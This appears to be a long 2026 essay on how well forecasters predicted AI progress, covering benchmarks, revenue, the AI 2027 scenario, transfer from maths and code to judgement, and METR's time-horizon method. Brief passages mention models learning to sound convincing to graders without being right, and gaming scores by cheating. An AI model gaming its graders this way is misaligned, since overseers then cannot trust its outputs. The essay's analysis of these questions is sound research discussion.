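The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest errors were on revenue, which was nearly double the forecast, and public worry about AI, which was far lower than forecasters expected. The $4.7 billion starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even a correct figure, combined with the growth rates people assumed, would have led to a forecast of about $19 billion at most.

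In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. Benjamin Todd, who had argued a few months earlier that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, joined that August. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had been far closer, with a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026.

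Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. This was again well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The panel made a similar error about time horizons with much more recent data. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought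 that forecast was on track.

Todd concludes from results like these that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they said were six months away tended to take six to 18 months.

The ranking covers a year and a half in which AI improved unusually fast, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress would score well. The questions also overlap, since a single new model can break the record on several benchmarks at once. The ranking may already be changing. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts predicted.

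### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later, about 28 years earlier than that estimate.

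People who had seen more of the progress made smaller errors, but they were still wrong. In August and September 2025, the panel for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) answered an easier version of the question, in which AI only had to help substantially with a solution. Experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field. Todd's estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%, which he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted such a result. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

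The exact wording of such questions matters, because a forecaster could be wrong about what AI will achieve and still be right on the question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on which 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The results of 2026 do not clearly meet those terms, because OpenAI's model built on human mathematicians' approach and Levent Alpöge guided Claude.

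### Ajeya Cotra's forecast and its revision

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a good test because she had done well before. She came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, although she overestimated AI on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. In January, her median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. She abandoned that forecast in March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, because she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

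Cotra also gave a reason, on Planned Obsolescence, to expect horizons to grow faster as they lengthen. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a multi-year project nearly always consists of smaller ones. If long projects could always be divided into smaller tasks, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some systems managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks they probably can't always be, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But she thought the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

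By November the leading models had reached about 40 hours, well short of the 100 or more she had predicted in March for the end of the year. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the result can't be compared directly with either forecast. On these figures, though, her January median was too low, with the result near the top of her original range, and her March correction may turn out to be too large.

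Cotra predicted that AI would probably manage five specific tasks by the end of the year and probably would not manage five others. When she scored these predictions in August on Planned Obsolescence, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and models had finished two Pokémon games. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule. She could not find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party by itself, and it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

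### Predictions that came too early

For most of the field's history, the famous forecasting errors were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People who remember decades of such predictions have some reason to distrust new ones, especially from those building the technology.

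More systematic forecasts have not all underestimated AI progress either. An early analysis of the AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that its users had overestimated progress. In 2016 researchers asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Scott Alexander concluded in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* that their answers had been "just right" overall, though AI still could not fold laundry or play Angry Birds well. Steinhardt's contest drew more attention than either, perhaps because large errors are more newsworthy.

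Some dates from AI companies also look too early. Jack Clark of Anthropic expected that companies could build powerful AI by the end of 2026. That is less than a month away, and models still do poorly on METR's open-ended research tasks. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders say six months, it means six to 18. This is generous to them on short forecasts, but it doesn't justify stretching a ten-year forecast in the same way.

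The most detailed early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over coding and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Because the scenario includes numbers and dates, the group can calculate how fast each measure has moved relative to it. At a pace of 75%, a development that the scenario placed twelve months after publication would take sixteen months.

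In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. The figure depended on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. After more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, again depending on the method.

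The average includes some clear failures. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. The leading American company is also secure against professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but the authors do not think OpenAI or Anthropic is that secure. Their largest error was about public opinion, as the share of people naming AI as a top concern in their chosen survey did not grow. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began, which puts actual progress further behind the scenario's schedule.

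But they think the scenario was very accurate about early 2026, in the section titled "Coding Automation", and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. Todd points out that its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The *AI 2027* forecasters graded themselves and chose what to measure, so their results call for some caution. Their scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, not their median forecast, and most of them expected things to take longer. Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for AI that surpasses the best human programmers, while the group's model gave December 2028. He had added time for problems the model might have missed, and Lifland and colleagues report that he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. *AI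 2027* has therefore predicted faster progress than has occurred, but its error is much smaller than many readers expected from a story about superintelligence within three years.

### Why the forecasts missed

The most common explanation for forecasts being too low is that forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure this would last. Todd says he often chose a number halfway between the two trends, but AI stayed on the faster one. In January, Cotra similarly started from the long-run trend and raised its figure only modestly in case the recent speed-up was real.

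The LEAP panel's forecast in April 2026 fits this explanation well. To get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the 80% horizon would have to double about every seven months. That is roughly METR's trend since 2019, so the panel in effect extrapolated an old trend. If the horizon doubled every four months, as METR's measurements since 2024 suggest, it would pass six hours, which is what Todd predicted.

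Todd's second explanation is that he misread growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply a quantity by equal amounts, so going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first step as a gain of two percentage points will expect the next similar one to go from 10% to 12%. Early progress on a hard benchmark therefore looks trivial, and then the score seems to jump suddenly. Scores can't keep multiplying as they approach 100%, and forecasters can misjudge that slowdown too. Some forecasters who predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified reasoned that benchmarks fill up quickly once scores start to climb, but progress slowed sooner than they expected, for reasons Epoch AI could not fully explain.

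Todd was wrong about mathematics partly because he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems that have known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Many sceptics shared that expectation, and the results of 2026 are more direct evidence against it than a high benchmark score is.

Other errors came from guessing at companies' incentives or overreacting to news. Many forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous and invite scrutiny. On FrontierMath, forecasters overcorrected slightly after o3 greatly surprised them. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high after it.

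Forecasters can also underestimate progress by treating each possible improvement as doubtful. For his 2022 forecast on MATH, Steinhardt listed several improvements that might raise the score and assumed only some would happen. Most of them did, and developers also trained larger models on more data, which he had forgotten to include.

Forecasters can correct these mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his two main ones by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. But a forecaster who learns to trust the fastest recent trend will be too optimistic when it slows down. Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research had thought that unusually fast progress was plausible in 2025, and he moved his forecast dates later when it didn't happen.

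### Do errors about benchmarks carry over to transformative AI?

Forecasters can agree on how AI will do on every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about how much rising scores show about progress toward transformative AI. If Erdil is right about that, AI can beat every benchmark forecast without transformative AI being much closer.

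There is little evidence so far that people who forecast AI benchmarks accurately also have more accurate beliefs about the long run. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about existential risk. This result is only indirect evidence, because it concerns danger rather than dates and most of the questions were not about AI.

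Forecasters' success with the economy seems to strengthen the sceptics' case. Most of the people who underestimated AI's test scores also predicted, correctly, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. We would expect this if success on tests takes a long time to become useful work.

But almost everyone made the same prediction about the economy. Even Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". If people with early and late dates for AGI both predicted little economic effect by 2026, we can't use the small effect so far to judge which of them is right. It does count against anyone who expected mass unemployment by now. Economic evidence will become more informative over the next few years, when the two groups' predictions should start to differ.

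Revenue is harder for the sceptics to explain, because it measures what customers will pay for rather than how AI does on tests. It has beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, so for some time AI companies can grow much faster than anyone predicted without economists seeing a large effect on GDP.

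Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that although AI was reaching her milestones early, she should not necessarily raise her odds of extreme outcomes, such as AI taking over all AI research, to match. She had chosen the milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. If forecasters mostly ask questions with clear answers, their record will overstate how much they underestimate AI in general.

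The LEAP panel has revised its views modestly. Its members rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Experts gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. They answered before the mathematical results of that summer and autumn.

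Those dates are close to much older ones. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047. Between these surveys, AI beat many expectations, but the typical expert date hardly moved. The surveys used different definitions and asked different people, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that experts give substantially different answers when researchers reword the question. Still, the pattern suggests either that experts do not think the recent gains bear much on the arrival date, or that many of them have not worked out how the two are connected.

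The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One of its questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

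## Do gains in mathematics and coding predict gains elsewhere?

The typical dates experts gave for human-level AI hardly changed while AI was beating expectations on tests. Whether the experts were right not to change them depends largely on transfer, which is how much progress on one kind of task comes with progress on another. Gains in mathematics and programming have come with gains on many other tests that have clear right answers. There is less evidence about work that needs judgement. Models are further behind on that work but also seem to be improving.

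The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, made the best-known argument against assuming that gains in one area will carry over to others. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the point that people who call an early success a first step assume that there is a last step and that the same path leads to it. Someone climbing a hill is making real progress, but that doesn't mean they will reach the sky if they keep going.

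Chess programs played like beginners in the late 1950s and got stronger for forty years, until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Anyone who extrapolated their ratings could have predicted that victory fairly well. But the programs improved by searching more positions and using better formulas to judge them. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second on special chess chips, and its formula scored features such as the safety of the king. Doubling its speed would have improved only its chess.

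Today's models are different because one network does all the tasks. Developers first train it to predict all kinds of text, then train it further on particular skills. A larger network or a better training method can therefore improve its answers about law and chemistry as well as its proofs. This answers Dreyfus's objection as it applies to chess but not his broader objection, because a model could improve at many tasks without getting closer to an ability that none of them requires.

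### One score for many benchmarks

Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, as we would expect if abilities transfer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Most benchmarks can distinguish between models only briefly, since early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. But models that have taken both an old test and a new one let us put the two on the same scale, much as shared opponents let us compare chess players who have never met.

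The method gives each model a number for its capability, C. It gives each benchmark a number for its difficulty, D, and another for how sharply scores rise with capability, α. The predicted score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model whose capability is one unit higher should score 73% if α is 1, and 95% if α is 3.

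A capability scale fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The fit doesn't use release dates, but the capability of the best models still rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

A single number for each model explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula fits, not the share of variation that one common factor would explain in a factor analysis, the method psychologists use to study general intelligence. That share is hard to calculate from these data because fewer than a fifth of the model-benchmark pairs have a score.

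The combined scale also predicts METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. The conversion is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured. Adding 0.55 units a year to GPT-5's score gives about 3.36 by 20 November 2026, which converts to a horizon of 41 hours. The leading models that month had horizons of about 40 hours. The match is partly luck, since METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but Ryan Greenblatt's forecast after GPT-5 was much further off, implying 15 hours. A trend drawn from many kinds of test would have predicted progress in software quite well.

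Scores in mathematics and coding can rise alongside scores in other areas even when skill in one area doesn't transfer to another. Newer AI models generally have more computing power, more data and more specialised training in everything their developers care about, which can raise many scores at once. Suppose one team at a company trains a model on contracts and another trains it on geometry, and neither kind of training helps with the other task. If both teams do more each year, the two scores will still be strongly correlated. If the contracts team then stops work, progress on contracts will stop too, however well the model does at geometry.

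Claude models did better than the formula predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies had trained their models for different things. They also say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it because it was simple.

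Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. The combined scale can show that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 across many tests, but it is less clear that a steady rise of 0.55 units a year means AI is improving steadily.

### Why verifiable tasks may run ahead

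Developers make faster progress in mathematics and coding partly because both fields provide a checker that is quick, cheap to run and hard to fool. They need one for reinforcement learning, where they have to mark a model's attempts at a huge number of problems.

It is much harder to check whether a model has chosen a good direction for research. The answer may take years to emerge, and experts may disagree about it even then. Developers can pay people to grade the model's choices, or have another model do it. But human grading is slow and expensive, and a model trained to satisfy any grader may learn to sound convincing without being right.

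Some measurements fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. Progress had not clearly accelerated on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. A computer can check those answers too, but models have to produce them without outside tools, a setup that developers had not focused on in recent training. There was only about a year of earlier data, so a speed-up could have gone unnoticed. If there was none, fast progress takes more than answers that are easy to check, because the training also has to resemble the task.

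Coding agents' results inside OpenAI are uneven, and verifiability doesn't fully explain why. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of how coding agents affect its own research. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). Engineers can test such code, so the failures probably have other causes, such as how much an agent needs to know about the company's existing systems.

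### METR's new tasks

By the spring of 2026 the best models had outgrown METR's benchmark. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues included longer tasks, which could have revealed a limit that the shorter ones had hidden, but time horizons kept growing exponentially. Faisal reported that they were doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

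Results differed on the update's open-ended tasks, which required judgement, but two of the findings are hard to reconcile. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar marks a competent attempt and "useful" means that a researcher would want to run the evaluation. In that case, the models had improved noticeably over the year but had not yet produced anything METR needed.

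The models are currently weak at scoring philosophical arguments, but that is little evidence of how fast they are improving. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. People have to grade the work, which limits how much of it METR can measure, and good judges may disagree. The update's title describes the relevant capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

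### How far behind is judgement?

If two abilities improve at the same rate, the weaker one reaches the same level later. METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in several fields besides software, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The delay depends on both the gap and the rate of improvement. This table shows how long a field would take to reach the 40-hour horizon that leading models had in software in November 2026.

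| Current horizon in the field | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 24 minutes | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.4 minutes | 3.0 years | 5.8 years | 10.0 years |

A field a hundred times behind software would therefore reach software's present level in two years if its horizon doubled as fast as software's, but would take more than six if it doubled only once a year. In the slower case, software would also pull further ahead. Critics who point only to the size of today's gap have not shown that the delay will be long.

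Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, makes this argument for judgement in general. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and that people mistake weaker performance for slower improvement. One of his main examples is a Redwood Research benchmark of over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the researchers compare their scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they would match the experts in the first half of 2028.

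Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste, the ability to choose and design good experiments. Models must find the best way to do something, such as adapting another model to a particular task, and those with better taste need less computing power to reach the same result. Performance began to improve faster around the start of 2026. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 could not complete any tasks in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

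These results count against the idea that AI is improving only at mathematics and code. But the benchmarks of arguments and research taste turn judgement into something a computer can score, and a developer can train a model to improve that score. That supports Todd's view that verifiability is a matter of degree, but gains on these benchmarks are weaker evidence about judgement that nobody has found a way to score. Todd himself accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

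Some of his other evidence is weaker. He reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these brought in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. This shows demand for them, but a cheap book can sell without being as good as one by a skilled author. He also quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who in January called AI's output mostly "garbage". Four months later, Griffin said that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with doctorates in finance weeks or months. His change of mind is striking, but it is one person's report about one firm.

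Work outside benchmarks is also messier. METR's software tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR compares models with people who know as little about the project as a new employee. In its earlier research, models did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the similar gap between OpenAI's internal work and METR's original tasks. As with judgement, whether the gap is closing matters more than its size.

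### Uneven progress within mathematics

Even within mathematics, progress in one branch does not necessarily carry over to another. In an interview with Epoch AI before the major proofs of 2026, University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said he thought models were strong at proving inequalities, where they could write code to explore examples and developers probably had plenty of training data. He said they were "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory.

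Litt said that when he asked a model to prove something in algebraic geometry, it mostly looked for the statement, or something close to it, in the literature and then added a step or two of reasoning. When he asked a question in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, it made a real attempt at the problem. The models had a specialist's knowledge of algebraic geometry but not a specialist's techniques. A graduate student who knew as much about the field could reason much further.

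But Litt thought that in mathematics, as in any other field, the biggest obstacle to automating research was that models could not do tasks that take a person six months. Once they could do software engineering tasks of that length, he would not be surprised if they also began to do high-quality mathematical research.

Events followed roughly that order. Greenblatt's report on software projects of that length came in April 2026, and in May an AI system disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in a plane. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. That problem belongs to number theory, one of the fields in which Litt had found the models weak. Litt had named a development in coding that would make progress in mathematics more likely, and both then happened.

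That is some of the best evidence for transfer. Practice on long software projects may have taught models to persist, check their work and combine many ideas, all of which also help with proofs. But developers may instead have trained their models separately on number theory, and outsiders don't know enough about the training to tell which explanation is right. Levent Alpöge's guidance may also have made up for some of the model's weaknesses.

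Litt was also unsure whether creativity is a separate ability. He had said that models lacked good ideas, and he agreed with his interviewer that this seemed to be in tension with his view that they mainly needed to work for longer. He said that a new technique is arguably a matter of putting a hundred different things together, which takes time, but he could not say whether it takes anything else. If time is enough, models with longer time horizons should eventually produce original ideas. Otherwise, they could become very good at long tasks and still depend on people for their best ideas.

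### More than proof

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have concluded too much from AI's success at proving theorems. His August 2026 essay, *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, describes the automation of mathematics as a process that began more than a century ago. Great mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation. Machines took that over completely, and over the last 40 years software has taken over much of the solving of equations and rearranging of formulas. Ord lists proof next, followed by asking the right questions and opening new fields, and he sees very little evidence that AI can do either of the last two.

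Part of his argument about questions is that mathematicians somehow find the interesting ones without first considering all the dull ones. The number of possible mathematical statements grows exponentially with their length, and there are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. If a machine could prove any true statement in a microsecond but simply worked through the possible statements, the stars would burn out before it reached the problem about distances that AI solved in May.

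Ord uses information theory to estimate how much a person contributes by posing a precise question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the proposition it asks about except for one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them. Bits don't measure effort, and the last one may take centuries to find. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has been open since 1859. But a person who gives a machine a precise conjecture has already supplied nearly all the information in the theorem.

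Starting a new field is even less like proving a theorem. Before the seventeenth century there was no probability theory, so nobody could state most of the questions it answers. Ord says someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Ord thinks AI might learn to do these things, perhaps very quickly, and that there is little evidence either way. He has doubts because developers have no good benchmark for asking questions, and so no good reward to train with. Models would have to pick up the skill from reading mathematics or from learning to prove things. The results in the months after his essay do not settle the matter, because the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were questions that people had already asked.

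### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel quotes Ord's conclusion and replies that one could also say AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He accepts that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, but thinks this limitation matters much less in AI research.

His reason is that mathematics and AI research have different aims. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and they care about many conjectures mainly because working on them might produce new theories. Inventing group theory, for example, mattered more than settling any one puzzle. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or produces a better model, and they don't much care whether anyone can explain why it works. So working through a long list of possible improvements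 might be a very good way to build AI, even though working through a long list of conjectures would be a poor way to do mathematics.

Patel also thinks that much AI research combines existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017, and many of them had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to carry information across long sequences. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that knew all the relevant work and persistently tried combinations might have found it, and AI has been solving mathematical problems in this way.

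The comparison is persuasive for the many small improvements that a company can test quickly, but weaker when tests are expensive. A computer can check a proof at little cost, but a researcher may need a large training run to find out whether an idea works, and an idea that helps a small model can fail in a large one. Ord's point about questions then applies to experiments. If there are far more possible experiments than a company can afford, someone has to choose well among them, which takes the kind of research taste that is hardest to measure.

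In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, because the reader did and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agrees that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't be his video editor. But he points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated AI research to produce that much progress in a single year.

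Another critic, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part of AI research is defining what to measure. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist. For example, during the first stage of training, developers measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also measure how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

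He adds that methods developed for one purpose have often proved useful for many others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it now generates images as well as text. Companies first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many fields. This is better evidence for transfer than a correlation between benchmarks, because it shows what happened elsewhere after a change in training. But the companies later trained those models on other kinds of work too, so transfer may not explain all of their wider usefulness.

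Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the production of training data. Patel's answer draws on a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it more carefully and generated artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this without being experts in law or medicine, so Patel thinks AI could too.

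That addresses data for the first stage of training better than it addresses Wu's point about measurement. A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at designing an experiment or choosing a research question. METR's evaluation-design task is close to the work Wu had in mind, since it requires a model to devise a good measure of something hard to measure. Opus 5.5's performance on it was only borderline.

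### Results that would decide between them

Researchers have observed that scores rise together across benchmarks with clear answers, and that models are also improving on several tests of judgement. They have not shown how much of the improvement on judgement tests comes from training on mathematics and code. Patel is making an inference in going from mathematics to all of AI research, and so are the sceptics who expect judgement to remain a bottleneck for a long time.

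AI companies could test whether training in mathematics and code improves other work by giving one of two copies of a model further training in those subjects. Experts could then grade both copies' legal advice, research proposals and evaluation designs without knowing which copy produced them. If the extra training improved that work substantially, success in mathematics would be much stronger evidence of progress elsewhere. If it made no difference, models could still improve at judgement, but developers would have to train for it separately, and a surprising proof by a model would give little reason to expect better judgement sooner.

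Outsiders can learn something by repeating METR's tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, by November 2027. If METR's staff regularly use model-designed evaluations by then, the sceptics' best current example will no longer hold. But it will be hard to argue that models' judgement is only a couple of years behind their software skills if they can do ten weeks of software work and their evaluations are still of no use to METR.

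The most telling result for Patel's argument would be a training method that AI systems discovered largely by themselves and that improved models at work neither the systems nor their developers were targeting, such as Patel's own example of video editing.

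## What can benchmark scores hide?

A benchmark stands in for something harder to measure, usually whether an AI system would be useful in real work. The score can rise faster than the usefulness. A model may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have trained it for that kind of question. The tasks may suit machines better than most work does, and an impressive success rate may still be too low for an employer. Scores can also understate what a model can do. METR's time horizon is a good example to check for all these errors, because few measurements have had as much influence on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and METR publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to check them.

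### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. The original set had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person at most 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems that take at least eight hours.

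The people METR pays to attempt the tasks generally get the same instructions as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, in which one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times. The curve that METR fits to the results is S-shaped, and for a task that takes a person time t its formula is

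P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the combined scale for benchmarks, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

For GPT-5, h was 2 hours 17 minutes, but the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the curve reached 80% at only 25 minutes. These figures imply that β was about 0.56, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These chances are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which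 tasks GPT-5 reliably completes can get more from it than its average suggests.

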